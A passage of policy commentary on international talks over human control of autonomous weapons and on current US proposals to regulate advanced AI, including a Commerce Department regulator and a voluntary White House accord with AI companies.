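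Russia chose to use the blocking power that the consensus rule gave it. Supporters could leave the convention's talks and write a treaty elsewhere, as governments did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, but the United States, Russia and China have joined neither of those treaties. All of these talks concern a smaller step than the example treaty, since a rule about human control over a weapon would still let each government decide when to go to war. Governments that would not accept the word "negotiate" for such a rule are unlikely to accept a panel that can veto their attacks.

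Current US plans for governing AI keep control within the country. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by the news outlet Transformer in December 2026, describes three major proposals in Congress to regulate the most advanced AI. Each would put a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the US government block dangerous models. The White House accord of September 2026 is a set of voluntary commitments by AI companies. Six of those companies have since agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors of their choice.
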